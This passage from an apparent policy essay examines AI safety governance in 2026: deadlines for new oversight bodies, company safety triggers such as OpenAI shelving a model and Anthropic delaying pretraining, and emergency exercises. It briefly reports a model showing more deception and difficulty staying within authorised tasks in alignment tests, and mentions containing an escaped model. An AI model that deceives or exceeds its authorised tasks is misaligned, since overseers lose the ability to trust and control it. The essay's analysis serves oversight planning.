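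These are investments in standing capacity and sensing. The first deadline is 93 days after signature, which is fairly quick for new institutions. But the minimum standards for internal controls are due a month after the auditors, so the auditors may start work before they know what to audit against. A company can also meet the December deadline without showing how fast its new team could contain an escaped model.

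### Company triggers in practice

OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to an if-then commitment that worked. The company had planned to release the model in October. It shelved the release after the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal described more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so the decision delayed it by only weeks. But the company set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results itself. Outsiders can't tell what it would have done if the model had narrowly failed and a rival had been about to release a better one.

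Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI development, which is met if the company observes or expects such a speed-up. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. It was not relying on what it had observed from current models.

Acting on an expectation gives a company more time to build safeguards, which is the purpose of Karnofsky's buffer. But an expectation is a poor trigger for outsiders, because they cannot check when Anthropic's staff began to expect the speed-up. A company could also put off an expensive safeguard by being slower to expect the speed-up. METR's finding, published five days earlier, at least gave outsiders some independent evidence. A firmer trigger would specify a measurement and a threshold, have an outside evaluator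 do the measuring, and state what the company must do and within how many days.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, so it was discretionary rather than a response to a trigger.

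The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay's effect in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026). Its median estimate was that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, about 5 to 7 per cent of its length. Smaller-scale research continues at Anthropic during the delay. If the estimate is roughly right, governments and other companies gain almost no extra time to prepare. The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic's staff use it to fix a security gap that could have let someone steal the model.

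### Rehearsals and what they can measure

Exercises can show which step is slowest before there is an emergency. South Korea's pneumonia exercise of December 2019 may have helped its officials, although nobody can say how much.

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that AI companies were also preparing for the aftermath of a catastrophe. Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a 'catastrophic' event insiders call inevitable* (2026) summarises Curi's report. The event they have in mind is most likely a cyberattack that knocks out services such as banking or the internet, and they are rehearsing how the public and Washington might turn against them. These rehearsals could prepare executives for hearings and protests, but they don't test how long their engineers would need to cut off an agent.

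Governments and research institutes have mostly used exercises to broaden people's thinking. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by the Canadian institute CIGI working with the government's Privy Council Office, explores several ways AI could develop and what each would mean for security. Chatham House reports that its exercises pushed participants to consider the wider consequences of their policies, and that the experts it interviewed valued such exercises. Participants' approval is weak evidence that the exercises would help them do better in an emergency.

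The American cybersecurity agency CISA has come closer to testing a response. In 2024 it ran two exercises on AI security incidents with companies and other agencies. It used what it learned to write a playbook for sharing information, which it published in January 2025.

An exercise could also directly test the choice between authority and plans. Organisers could randomly give teams of officials either general emergency powers or the same powers plus a detailed playbook. Half the teams in each group would face the attack described in the playbook, and half would face one that only resembles it. Observers would record when each team recognised the attack, diagnosed it, settled who could act and completed its response. For teams that had the playbook but faced the attack it didn't describe, observers would also record how long they took to stop following it.
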